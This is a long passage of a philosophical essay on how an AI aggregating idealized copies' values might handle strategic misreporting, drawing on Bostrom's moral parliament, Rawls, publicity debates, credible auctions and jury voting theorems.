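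Even a full record may be hard to interpret. Suppose the copy learns about the averaging rule and then chooses to read only the most alarming studies of flooding. It comes to want 10 million because of their findings, but it chose them to influence the average. The AI would have to work out what the copy would have wanted after a balanced course of reading. MetaEthical.AI has a similar difficulty. One reader of the summary asked how anyone could measure a distortion of value or tell how unrelated it was. The AI could also make the opposite mistake. If the copy had honestly changed its mind from 6 million to 10 million and the AI treated the change as strategic, the town would spend 3.67 million when it should have spent 5 million.

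A third approach is to remove the motive. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied AIs that learn their values gradually. Such an AI already has some values while it is learning, and these may give it a reason to influence what it learns next. Armstrong worked out when this is a problem for certain kinds of AI and described an "indifferent" one that avoids it entirely. A copy of Ruth that was indifferent to which values the AI reading it found would have no reason to rewrite them. But Armstrong could design his agent freely, while a copy of Ruth has to remain recognizably Ruth. The designer would have to stop the copy from caring how its values affect the budget without changing how much it cares about floods.

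A designer who cannot meet these demands could read the copies' values and still pool them with a strategy-proof rule. Under the median, the budget stays at 3 million even if a copy makes itself want 10 million instead of 6 million, so the copy gains nothing by rewriting its values. But the designer would have to give up the average, the Borda count and the extra weight for strong wishes, all of which reading the values was supposed to make safe.

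## The case for hiding the pooling rule

A copy can exploit a pooling rule only if it knows something about the rule. A designer could therefore pool the reports by whatever rule seems best and hide it from the copies. This is a form of *shielding*, which means designing the idealization so that participants do not know some fact about the pooling. The clearest precedent is Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he proposed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct.

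### The moral parliament

Bostrom described the model, which he was developing with Toby Ord, in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* A person unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone with 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total happiness, would mostly act selfishly. But they might donate some of their income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other matters to get it.

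Under ordinary voting, a bloc with more than half the seats would always win and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. But "unbeknownst to the delegates", the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. The delegates' belief in a lottery gives small blocs something to bargain with, and the actual rule avoids the drawbacks of leaving decisions to chance.

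Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, keep this device and call the rule that delegates believe is in force *proportional chances voting*. Before each vote, delegates can trade votes on different motions, introduce new options or agree to support a compromise. Delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but this parliament is imaginary, so Newberry and Ord think "we are free to stipulate their ignorance".

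Proportional chances voting is mathematically like random ballot, but Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. A delegate who votes for a compromise over their favourite is misreporting, but the other delegates know this and welcome it, and Bostrom's device is meant to produce fair deals rather than honest ballots.

### Two blocs and a compromise

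Suppose 60 delegates favour A and 40 favour B. Each delegate values their own option at 1 and the other at 0. If they believe in the lottery and make no deal, the larger bloc expects 0.6 and the smaller bloc 0.4. Both blocs value a compromise, C, at 0.8, which is more than either expects from the lottery, so all 100 delegates vote for C and it wins. The larger bloc accepts the compromise only because of its false belief. If it had known the real rule, it would have voted for A and got 1.

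Now suppose the larger bloc values C at only 0.5. If a deal has to commit everyone to one option, the larger bloc refuses, because it expects 0.6 without a deal. Both blocs vote for their favourites, and A wins by 60 votes to 40. The smaller bloc gets 0 instead of the 0.4 it expected. Belief in the lottery helps a minority bargain but does not protect it when bargaining fails.

The blocs might also agree to divide their votes between two options. Models of bargaining often allow such deals, as *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) does. If the delegates cast 60 votes for C and 40 for A, the larger bloc expects 0.7 and the smaller bloc 0.48, so both prefer this to no deal. But C wins outright because it has the most votes, which leaves the larger bloc with 0.5.

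| Value of C to the larger and smaller blocs | Agreement | What the blocs expect | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | All vote for C | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | None | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 60 votes for C, 40 for A | 0.7 and 0.48 | 0.5 and 0.8 |

With these values, both blocs prefer a division of votes between A and C to no deal only if C gets more than half the votes. The larger bloc therefore always ends up with an outcome it would have refused if the other side had proposed it openly. The false belief can hurt either bloc, depending on which kinds of deals they can make.

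### Getting honest ballots

In a footnote, Newberry and Ord suggest that designers could "similarly sidestep" the incentive to misreport that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes. They do not explain how, but one way would be to have the copies believe that their ballots will be counted under a strategy-proof rule, and then count them under a different one.

Random ballot would be a poor choice for the rule the copies believe in, because it gives a copy a reason to name its true favourite but no reason to rank the other options carefully, and a Borda count needs the whole ranking. A better choice would be the lottery that draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A copy that believes in this rule does best to rank every option honestly. In the town with the bequest, the designer could then apply a Borda count and choose the library, and the clinic's supporters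 would have had no reason to move the library to last place.

This is consistent with the theorem. Some copy could still gain by misreporting at some profile, but it would not realize this because it would be wrong about the rule.

Newberry and Ord can simply stipulate that their delegates don't know the pooling rule, because the delegates represent theories and exist only in a thought experiment. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a later use of the model, in which extrapolated delegates representing billions of humans negotiate and vote on what the AI will do, and it traces the idea to Bostrom's post. A designer who ran such delegates would have to hide the rule from them, although they are supposed to know more than any living person, and it is unclear how long they would remain ignorant of it.

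Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose building a parliament out of language models, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The delegates would believe that proportional chances voting decides the outcome, when in fact the answer with the highest total score would win. The researchers tested only how well the models score answers, so their results do not show whether the false belief would change the delegates' behaviour.

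### Withholding the rule without lying about it

A designer who does not want to deceive the copies could tell them only that the rule is one of several. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) studies voters in this position who also know how everyone else has voted.

One of their examples has five voters. Two rank the options A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. The rule is either a Borda count or a runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places until one has a majority. If everyone is honest, A wins the Borda count and C wins the runoff. One of the voters who likes A best considers reporting B, C, A:

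| Report of one voter who ranks A, B, C | Winner under Borda | Winner under the runoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | A | C |
| B, C, A | C | B |

The misreport changes the winner from the voter's last choice to its second under the runoff, but from its first choice to its last under the Borda count. The milder misreport B, A, C would also make B win the runoff, but it would turn A's Borda victory into a three-way tie. A cautious voter who does not know the rule might therefore report honestly.

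How much uncertainty about the rule helps depends on how cautious the voters are. Holliday and Pacuit first considered voters who misreport only if they are certain to gain whichever rule applies. With three options and seven voters, at least one voter can be certain of gaining by misreporting in 29% of profiles when the voters know that the option with the most first places wins. The figure falls to 9% when they think the rule might instead be the runoff. But it is also 9% when they know the rule is the runoff, so a designer willing to use the runoff could get the same protection by announcing it.

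Hiding the rule works better with other pairs of rules. Holliday and Pacuit proved that, with three options and at least four voters, no voter can be certain of gaining by misreporting if the rule might be either a Borda count or a related method that repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. If voters knew which of the two rules was in use, they could sometimes be certain of gaining under either one. With four options, a voter can sometimes be certain of gaining even without knowing which of the two is in use.

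Uncertainty about the rule can also increase misreporting. Some voters will misreport whenever they might gain and cannot lose. With three options and seven voters, these voters have a reason to misreport in more profiles when they are unsure whether the rule is a Borda count or the runoff than when they know which it is. A misreport that would be pointless under one rule may be worth trying in case the other applies.

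In the flood budget example, suppose the copy that wants to spend 6 million knows that the others have reported 2 and 3 million, but not whether the town will use the average or the median. Reporting 10 million raises the average and leaves the median unchanged, so the copy loses nothing by exaggerating. Exaggerating would be riskier if the copy did not know the other reports either. They could be 3 and 9 million, in which case an honest report would make the median 6 million and a report of 10 million would raise it to 9 million.

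Even without knowing the rule, an idealized copy would probably estimate how likely each rule was and choose the report with the best prospects. If all the copies made the same estimates, the hidden choice of rule would be a lottery to them, and the limits that Gibbard proved in 1977 for voting by lottery would apply.

Participants can agree to have the rule withheld, which is an advantage over lying about it. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of a hiring committee whose members consider all the possible rules reasonable and want less strategic voting. The members might be glad for the chair to keep the choice of rule secret until after the vote. The chair would have to choose the rule before seeing the ballots, so that the chair couldn't pick whichever one produced their own favourite.

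### Hiding the pooling or the other reports

A designer could go further and hide the pooling itself. Ruth's copy would then write "library", and the three copies setting the flood budget would report their true ideals, because each would think it was deciding alone.

But a considerate copy may give a different answer when it thinks it is deciding for everybody. The copy that wants 6 million might report 4 million out of respect for neighbours who want to spend less. The designer would then average that figure with the neighbours' own reports, counting their wishes twice. The copies also could not look for a compromise.

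Hiding only the other reports, as a secret ballot does, prevents misreports that depend on knowing them. Ruth's copy voted for the clinic because it knew that the other four were split two to two. *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine, 2018) describes cases in which voters with the same true preferences reach different equilibria because they know different things about one another. However, secrecy does little to stop exaggeration when reports are averaged, as Puppe and Rollmann's experiment showed.

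Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted to prevent a different problem, the formation of factions. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that if well-informed citizens deliberate without communicating with one another, their many small differences will produce the general will, which aims at the common good. But when citizens form factions, each faction in effect casts a single vote, and a large enough faction imposes its private opinion on everyone.

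Keeping copies from communicating would make collusion harder, for example under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, but would not stop one copy from misreporting alone. It also conflicts with CEV's condition that people grow up together.

### Hiding who one is

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about how societies work, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so they cannot design principles to benefit themselves.

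A partial veil would prevent selfish misreports. If the park would raise the value of Ruth's house, a copy that did not know which house was Ruth's could not favour the park for that reason. But the copy could still vote for the clinic for the good of the town.

Rawls's full veil would remove this motive too, because it also hides people's convictions about what is good. Everyone behind it has the same information and reasons, so one person's reasoning can stand for everybody's. A copy would then have no disagreement to exploit, but a designer would also have no verdict of Ruth's own to pool.

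Yudkowsky suggests a narrower safeguard in his 2004 paper on CEV. He discusses a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world, then tells the reader "I'll delete your name from any advice you give me" and asks what general policy they would recommend. Unlike someone behind Rawls's veil, Dennis knows who he is. He also knows about the deletion, so the safeguard does not depend on a secret.

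Deleting names makes it useless to ask for a personal favour, but people can still recommend a general policy because of whom it will benefit. Dennis could ask the AI to give the world to whoever first claimed it, if he thought he was that person. The safeguard also doesn't prevent exaggerated budgets or votes for a second choice, since neither requires a name.

### Objections to the moral parliament

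In 2014, members of the online forum LessWrong tried to make Bostrom's model more precise in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Several of their objections concern what the delegates believe.

One problem, which a commenter called Harras first raised about Bostrom's post, is that delegates who believe in a lottery do not see the danger of splitting their votes. Suppose 88 of 100 delegates are divided into eight blocs of 11, and each bloc has a different favourite. These delegates value their own favourite at 1, the other blocs' favourites at 0.95, and a terrible option, X, at 0. The other 12 delegates want X. If everyone votes for their own favourite, each of the eight blocs expects about 0.84 from the lottery. If all 88 delegates united behind one option, most of them would expect slightly less, so they have no reason to unite. But the real rule takes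 the option with the most votes, so X wins although 88% of the delegates think it is terrible.

One reply was to hold only votes between two options or to use approval voting. Another was to eliminate the least popular option in each round, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds and think each vote is the only one. The other blocs' votes would gradually combine and defeat X. But the designer would have to interfere with the delegates' memories as well as deceive them about the rule.

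Another contributor imagined a single decision between A and B. The slightly more probable theory favours A by a tiny margin, and the other theory counts A as vastly worse than B. The parliament chooses A, because the delegates who strongly prefer B have nothing to trade for votes. Someone suggested adding dummy bills that the parliament would never carry out, without telling the delegates that these bills were dummies. The delegates who wanted B could then get it by giving up votes on a dummy bill. But if they cared even more about the dummy bill, they might give up B and get nothing in return.

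The delegates could instead negotiate over many real decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply their bargaining method to an example in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She divides her confidence equally between two theories, which disagree about both choices and differ on which choice matters more. If she applies the method to each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times, and the average outcome scores 0 on both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she applies it to the two choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This outcome scores 9 on both theories, because she follows each theory on the choice it ranks as more important.

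Bargaining gives delegates new reasons to misreport, even if they believe the lottery is real. A contributor to the 2014 discussion argued that a delegate who mildly opposes a bill should claim to oppose it completely, so that it can demand more for changing its vote. The reply was that the designer could decree that all delegates "wear their true utility functions on their sleeves". This would work, but a designer who can make the delegates' values visible can also read them, and so has much less need to hide the rule.

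Yudkowsky worried about delegates who would threaten to do something terrible to gain leverage. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail by stipulation but had no full definition of it. One contributor proposed replacing intelligent delegates with a fixed procedure for accepting or rejecting deals. That might suit a model of one person's moral uncertainty, but it defeats the purpose of consulting idealized copies, which is to use their intelligence.

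Participants in two Boston workshops had found another problem they could not solve. If an AI run by a parliament builds a more powerful successor, a majority of the delegates could vote for one that leaves out everybody else's values. Another contributor thought the believed lottery might help. In the example with two blocs, the bloc of 60 delegates would think the smaller bloc had a 40% chance of shutting them out, so both blocs would have a reason to ban such proposals in advance. But a bloc that expected to get the first opportunity might refuse the ban.

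### Compromise without a secret

A designer may be able to get delegates to compromise without giving them a false belief. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, address a problem with an openly announced random ballot. If the two blocs cannot make binding deals, every delegate does best to vote for its favourite, even when both blocs value C at 0.8. Heitzig and Simmons solve this by making the commitments part of the ballot.

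Under the MaxParC method, voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option 13 approves it if fewer than 13% of all voters do not approve it. The designer then draws one ballot at random and, from the options approved by the voter who cast it, chooses the one with the most approvals overall.

Suppose all 100 delegates rate their favourite at 100, the compromise, C, at 1 and the remaining option at 0. Everyone approves of C, so everyone's condition is met and C wins whichever ballot is drawn. If one delegate rates C at 0 to try to get their own favourite, 1% of the voters no longer approve of C, and everyone else's condition fails. The delegates then face a lottery worth 0.6 to one bloc and 0.4 to the other, which leaves the delegate who held out worse off.

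If the larger bloc values C at only 0.5, it can rate C at 0, which gives the smaller bloc a real 40% chance of getting B. Under Bostrom's device, the smaller bloc would only have believed it had this chance.

The disadvantage is that some decisions still depend on luck. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, the option most likely to win under MaxParC had, on average, about a 65% chance. Heitzig and Simmons think such methods are best suited to frequent everyday decisions, where luck evens out. For larger decisions, they suggest dividing something other than the chance of winning, such as a budget or seats in a parliament. An AI could divide resources in the same way, which would remove both the lottery and the need for secrecy, but only when the matter in dispute can be divided.

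## The case for telling participants how their answers are pooled

Disclosure can encourage strategic misreporting. Copies that knew about the averaging rule reported 0, 0 and 10 million for flood defences. Defenders of disclosure reply that secrecy does more harm, because it can distort even honest answers, wrong the people it deceives, prevent useful bargains and protect a dishonest organizer.

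### Answering for oneself or for everyone

A considerate copy's answer depends on how it expects the designer to use it. If the copy that wants to spend 6 million thinks it is deciding alone and answers 4 million for its neighbours' sake, averaging that answer with theirs counts their wishes twice and cuts the budget from 3.67 million to 3 million. If that copy had known about the averaging, it could have reported 6 million and relied on the average to account for the others' wishes.

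Consideration does no harm here if every copy shows the same amount of it. If all three copies move halfway from their own ideal to the average of the three ideals, they report about 2.83, 3.33 and 4.83 million, and the town still spends 3.67 million. But if some copies concede more than others, they lose influence to those that concede less.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he separated personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He wanted to ignore the external ones to avoid "double counting". Suppose five residents want a clinic for their own use and three want a library for theirs. Three more would use neither, but vote for the library because they are fond of the people who would use it. The library wins by six votes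 to five, and each of its users has in effect voted twice.

Dworkin's remedy would be drastic for idealized copies, because a designer who threw out verdicts based largely on external preferences would lose much of what idealization was meant to find. Ruth's copy, for example, may favour the library purely for the good of the town, which would make its verdict largely an external preference.

John Stuart Mill took nearly the opposite view of voting. In an 1861 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes, he argued that voters must consider the public interest and vote as if the election depended on them alone. If everyone does this, the reports are estimates of the same thing, and a good estimate takes the neighbours' needs into account. But if a copy also defers to the neighbours' opinions, lowering its figure because two of them think floods are unlikely,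 the town still counts that opinion twice when it averages in their figures.

A defender of shielding can reply that one instruction would solve most of this: "Give your own view, and we will take account of the others." This tells participants that their answers will be pooled, but not how. Yet how much a participant should adjust its answer for the others sometimes depends on the pooling rule. The median doesn't reflect how much anyone cares, so if one copy foresees a catastrophe, the copy with the middle answer might reasonably raise its own figure for that copy's sake. Under a rule that already gives extra weight to strong wishes, the same adjustment would count the first copy's alarm twice.

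A survey by OpenAI shows how the problem can arise in practice. About 1,000 people ranked possible chatbot answers, and OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the survey was meant to reveal individual preferences "without necessarily considering broader social factors", such as large-scale political persuasion. Reviewers at OpenAI considered those factors afterwards. If participants had already allowed for the same factors in their rankings, the final decision would have counted them twice.

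### Who is owed an explanation

Secrecy may wrong someone even when it improves the decision. In 1874 the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, because an elite knows the true theory and manages a population that believes something else. Williams thought that a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. A pooling rule that works only if the copies are wrong about it depends on the same kind of misunderstanding.

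Under Rawls's *publicity condition*, everyone must know the principles of justice as well as if they had agreed to them, and must know that everyone else knows them too. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes this from two weaker requirements. One rules out any moral theory that could ever direct everyone it applies to not to believe it. The other rules out any theory that could direct even some of those people not to believe it.

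When these tests are extended from moral theories to pooling rules, the result depends heavily on who belongs to the group. Bostrom's parliament fails even the weakest test if the group is its delegates, since they must all be wrong about the rule. It can pass Rawls's test, though, if the group is the real people whom the decision binds and they all know the rule.

The usual reasons for publicity favour counting the real people rather than their copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three: people can freely accept only constraints they understand, they can enjoy upholding fair institutions together only if they can see that they are doing so, and they are more likely to support institutions they can see are just. *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker's defence of publicity, adds that moral rules should be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others.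 A copy that submits one report and then stops running has no institutions to support and no one to teach. Copies that have "grown up farther together", as CEV imagines, have a better claim to be counted, because they have lived in something like a society.

This suggests a compromise in which real people know and endorse a rule that the designer hides from their copies. Immanuel Kant held in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The encyclopedia applies this test to a police raid. The local mafia would hide if the police announced the date, but the police can still publicly defend a general policy of surprise raids. A town could likewise debate its pooling rule at an open meeting and vote to keep it from the copies. Sidgwick's proposal goes further, since he also wanted to keep the policy of secrecy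 hidden.

The compromise is hard to carry out because a copy starts with the real person's memories. If Ruth votes for the rule at the meeting, her copy will remember the rule unless the designer removes that memory. The designer must then also prevent the copy, which knows far more than Ruth, from working the rule out again.

Endorsement by real people may not settle the matter either. The philosopher David Luban suggests that if a policy would fail once made public, this counts against it only if people would have good moral reasons to frustrate it. The mafia, for example, has no such reasons to avoid arrest. But delegates might have good reasons to refuse a compromise, as the bloc of 60 did when it valued the compromise at 0.5 and expected 0.6 without a deal. By this standard, hiding the rule to stop dishonest scoring is easier to defend than hiding it to extract concessions.

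Copies are also unusually good critics. Cholbi (2020) argues in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* that a moral theory must be open to public scrutiny to be justified. If the same holds for pooling rules, a designer who hides the rule from the copies loses the best available scrutiny. Ruth's copy could have warned the town that its rule might choose a project that three of the five copies rank last. The designer could get such advice by asking a separate set of copies to judge the rule, without collecting their verdicts on the bequest. Eggleston would not require even that, since he rejects all three versions of the publicity condition as question-begging and too demanding.

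### Bargaining when votes have a known value

Copies that care about different things can often help each other, but only if they know what their support is worth. Suppose three copies vote separately on a sea wall and a library:

| Copy | Value of the wall | Value of the library |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 10 |
| Third | −2 | −2 |

Under majority rule, both proposals fail by two votes to one. If the first two copies agree to support each other's project, both pass and each of the two gains 9. If proposals needed unanimous support, the deal would achieve nothing, because the third copy would still object. If the town drew one ballot at random for each proposal, the deal would raise each project's chance of passing from one third to two thirds, and each trader would gain 3 on average. A copy that did not know the rule could not tell whether the deal was worth a concession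 of 5 on some other matter.

The copies also need to know what they will vote on later, because delegates can do better by negotiating over several decisions together, as Jenny's two moral theories did. But Newberry and Ord warn that negotiating over every decision at once would be too complex to offer much practical guidance.

Defenders of Bostrom's device can answer that delegates can bargain if they share a belief about the rule, even if that belief is false. Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who must choose pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. Of her 100 imaginary delegates, 40 consider only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want the linguine, 10 care about both and want the curry, and 20 object only to pork. Newberry and Ord expect delegates who believe in a lottery to settle on the curry,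 because nobody strongly opposes it. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the 30 who want linguine and the 20 who object only to pork could choose the linguine and ignore the 10 who care about clams.

Revealing this rule could therefore make the compromise less inclusive. But the designer could hold a real lottery, as under MaxParC, to protect the ten without keeping the rule secret.

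Open bargaining can also harm those outside the deal. If the third copy valued the wall and the library at −10 each, the first two would still make their deal, gaining 18 between them, and the third would lose 20.

### When the secret gets out

A procedure that is safe only while its rule is secret stops being safe when someone publishes or guesses the rule. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI survey in which participants rated criteria for a good chatbot answer from −10 to 10 and could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. In the fuller version of the scoring, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A participant who knew this could write a criterion and rate it 10, giving it as much weight as a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average.

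OpenAI used these scores to study its models, not to decide how the models should behave. An organization that used the same formula to make decisions would give participants a reason to write many criteria and rate each one a 10. Publication also lets outsiders check the scores and try other ways of combining the ratings, because Hitzig and colleagues released the ratings along with the formula.

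Outside checks matter because organizers can cheat. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies auctioneers who communicate with each bidder privately. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid honestly. But if someone bids $100 and the next bid is $60, the auctioneer can charge $99 and say that another person bid $99. What the winner sees has an "innocent explanation", in the paper's term, because someone else could have bid $99. The paper quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

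Akbarpour and Li call a procedure *credible* if the organizer cannot gain by breaking its rules in ways that no participant could detect. Among the revenue-maximizing auctions they study, in which only the winner pays, no credible format can both collect each bid just once and make honest bidding the best strategy. A first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, is credible but rewards bidding below one's true value. An ascending auction is credible because an auctioneer who invents bids risks driving the real bidders away. It also rewards honesty, but it takes many rounds.

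The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism has the same weakness as the second-price auction, which is its simplest case. In the earlier example, the first copy valued A at 30 more than B and paid 20. If that copy could not see the others' reports, the organizer could claim that the others together preferred B by 29 and charge it 29.

A hidden pooling rule gives the organizer even more freedom, since participants who do not know the rule cannot recognize a departure from it. Even participants who know the rule may be unable to detect a departure, however. Suppose the copies that report 2 and 3 million tell each other their reports but cannot see the third. If the rule is the median, they know that the budget must lie between 2 and 3 million and can expose any figure outside that range. If the rule is the average, the organizer can announce anything from 1.67 to 5 million without contradicting what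 they know. Random ballot rewards honesty but is even harder to check, because an organizer who draws the ballot in private can pick any first choice that somebody submitted.

Methods of assigning pupils to schools also differ in how easily a departure from the promised rule can be detected. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, show that when applicants choose in a fixed order, two applicants' information is enough to expose any departure. Under deferred acceptance, another prominent method, some departures are much harder to detect.

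Distrust can also remove the incentive to be honest. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that bidders who fear cheating may stay away, and that the risk undermines the usual argument that a strategy-proof auction spares people from having to strategize. A bidder who expects to pay their full bid has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. A designer who wants honest reports from a strategy-proof rule therefore has to convince the copies that the rule is actually being used.

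Public announcements help but do not rule out every kind of cheating. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that even with them, a first-price auction may allow a secret deal between the seller and one bidder. An organizer who pools verdicts could make a similar deal with one copy.

A designer who still wants secrecy could seal the rule in advance, collect the reports, and then publish both. Real people could repeat the calculation, and the copies would have had no chance to exploit the rule. For the median or the average, the designer could publish the reports without names to protect people from pressure over what their copies had said. But sealing protects a rule only once, because the copies could know it by the next consultation. The designer would then need either a new secret rule or one that works even when the copies know it.

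## Whether idealized reasoners would want to misreport

Sealed rules, strategy-proof ballots and direct readings of people's values guard against copies that would misreport whenever they could gain by it, but idealized copies may not do this. A copy might have a reason to misreport if it wants a different outcome from the others, has evidence they lack, or cares more about what the group decides than why. Reflection could remove some of these reasons, and a copy that still had one might refuse to misreport because it objects to lying.

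### Copies that want different things

Copies that all reached the same first choice would have no reason to misreport. In CEV, Yudkowsky makes such agreement a condition for the AI to act on people's wishes, though his wording can read like a prediction that they will agree. He wants the AI to follow those wishes where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Where the AI cannot foresee what people would decide, it should leave their options open, and if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

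Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people will reach a demanding kind of agreement, in which most of those with power accurately understand what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. Preventing misreports does not require accuracy, because copies that all make the same moral mistake have no reason to mislead one another. But agreement among most is not enough, since a dissenting minority could still gain by misreporting. Significant motivation is not enough either, since a copy might agree that the clinic is best for the town and still prefer the park because it would raise the value of Ruth's house.

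The copies have to agree on which outcome is best in every decision that the designer will pool, though they can rank the other options differently. Accepting the same principle does not guarantee this agreement. Two parents may both believe that people should put their own children first, and for that reason want the town to fund different schools.

How much the copies would agree depends partly on what morality is. If there are moral truths that careful reasoners can discover, the copies could converge on them. If moral views rest only on people's attitudes, copies that start with different attitudes may refine them in different directions. Some disagreements may also involve no error, as when one person cares most about wilderness and another about music.

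Near agreement does not remove the incentive to misreport. Copies with ideals of 3, 3 and 4 million for the flood budget would still end up reporting 0, 0 and 10 million. In this case the misreporting would not change the decision, because both the honest reports and the false ones average 3.33 million.

Near agreement does make misreporting less rewarding. If the other two copies are honest, the copy that wants 4 million can move the budget only 0.67 million closer to its ideal, half as far as the copy that wanted 6 million could. A mild dislike of lying might outweigh this smaller gain, so partial agreement is more likely to prevent misreporting among copies that dislike lying.

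Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the same essay, also discusses how much groups with different moral views could achieve through compromise and trade. Trade might give them a better outcome than voting would, but it would not make them honest, because bargainers can gain by exaggerating their objections.

A designer could test for agreement by running the idealization on people with very different starting views and comparing the copies' first choices. If the copies reflected together, some might agree only out of conformity. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence of moral truth, but it would remove the incentive to misreport just as well as independent agreement would.

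### Jurors who want the same verdict

Even copies with identical aims can have reason to misreport. The *Condorcet jury theorem* states conditions under which a majority vote is more likely than any single voter to pick the better of two options. Most proofs of the theorem assume that people vote as their own information suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that it can be irrational for everyone to do this, even when they all want the better option to win.

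Suppose three jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Before the trial, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror receives a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. A conviction requires all three votes.

A juror whose evidence points to innocence thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, and would acquit if deciding alone. But that juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other two vote guilty. If those two are following their own evidence, both must have evidence of guilt. One piece cancels out the juror's own, and the other makes guilt 70% likely. The juror should therefore vote guilty, even though their own evidence points to innocence.

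This is consistent with the earlier claim that a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, because that claim assumes voters know which option they prefer. These jurors don't, and the other votes would help them find out. The problem can also arise under majority rule. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which voters decide whether to accept restrictions during an epidemic. If the risk is high, 90% of them receive an alarming signal, and if it is low, 40% do. Suppose there are five voters, high and low risk are equally likely beforehand, and four voters follow their signals. The fifth decides the result only if the others split two to two. Such a split is much less likely if the risk is high than if it is low. Given such a split, even a fifth voter who received an alarming signal should put the chance of high risk at only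 24%, and so should vote against the restrictions.

The jurors face a further difficulty, because if all three reason in the same way, they convict everyone. The table compares several ways of voting when half of all defendants are guilty:

| How the jurors vote | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their own evidence | 34% | 3% | 66% |
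| One always votes guilty, two follow their evidence | 49% | 9% | 70% |
| All vote guilty on evidence of guilt, and 31% of the time on evidence of innocence | 50% | 14% | 68% |
| All always vote guilty | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All share their evidence before voting | 78% | 22% | 78% |

The second and third rows are equilibria. The third is the more natural prediction for jurors who cannot arrange for one of them to behave differently from the others. In both, jurors reach more correct verdicts than they would by voting honestly, but they also convict more innocent people.

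*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) showed that when conviction requires a unanimous vote, the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. With the numbers used here, each juror on a jury of six would vote guilty 65% of the time after seeing evidence of innocence, and the jury would convict 19% of innocent defendants, compared with 14% for the smaller jury.

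Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (1997), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory with juries of three and six and evidence that was 70% accurate. When conviction required unanimity and the jurors could not deliberate, those with evidence of innocence voted guilty about 36% of the time in juries of three and 48% in juries of six. The predicted rates were 31% and 65%. Individual jurors therefore behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction.

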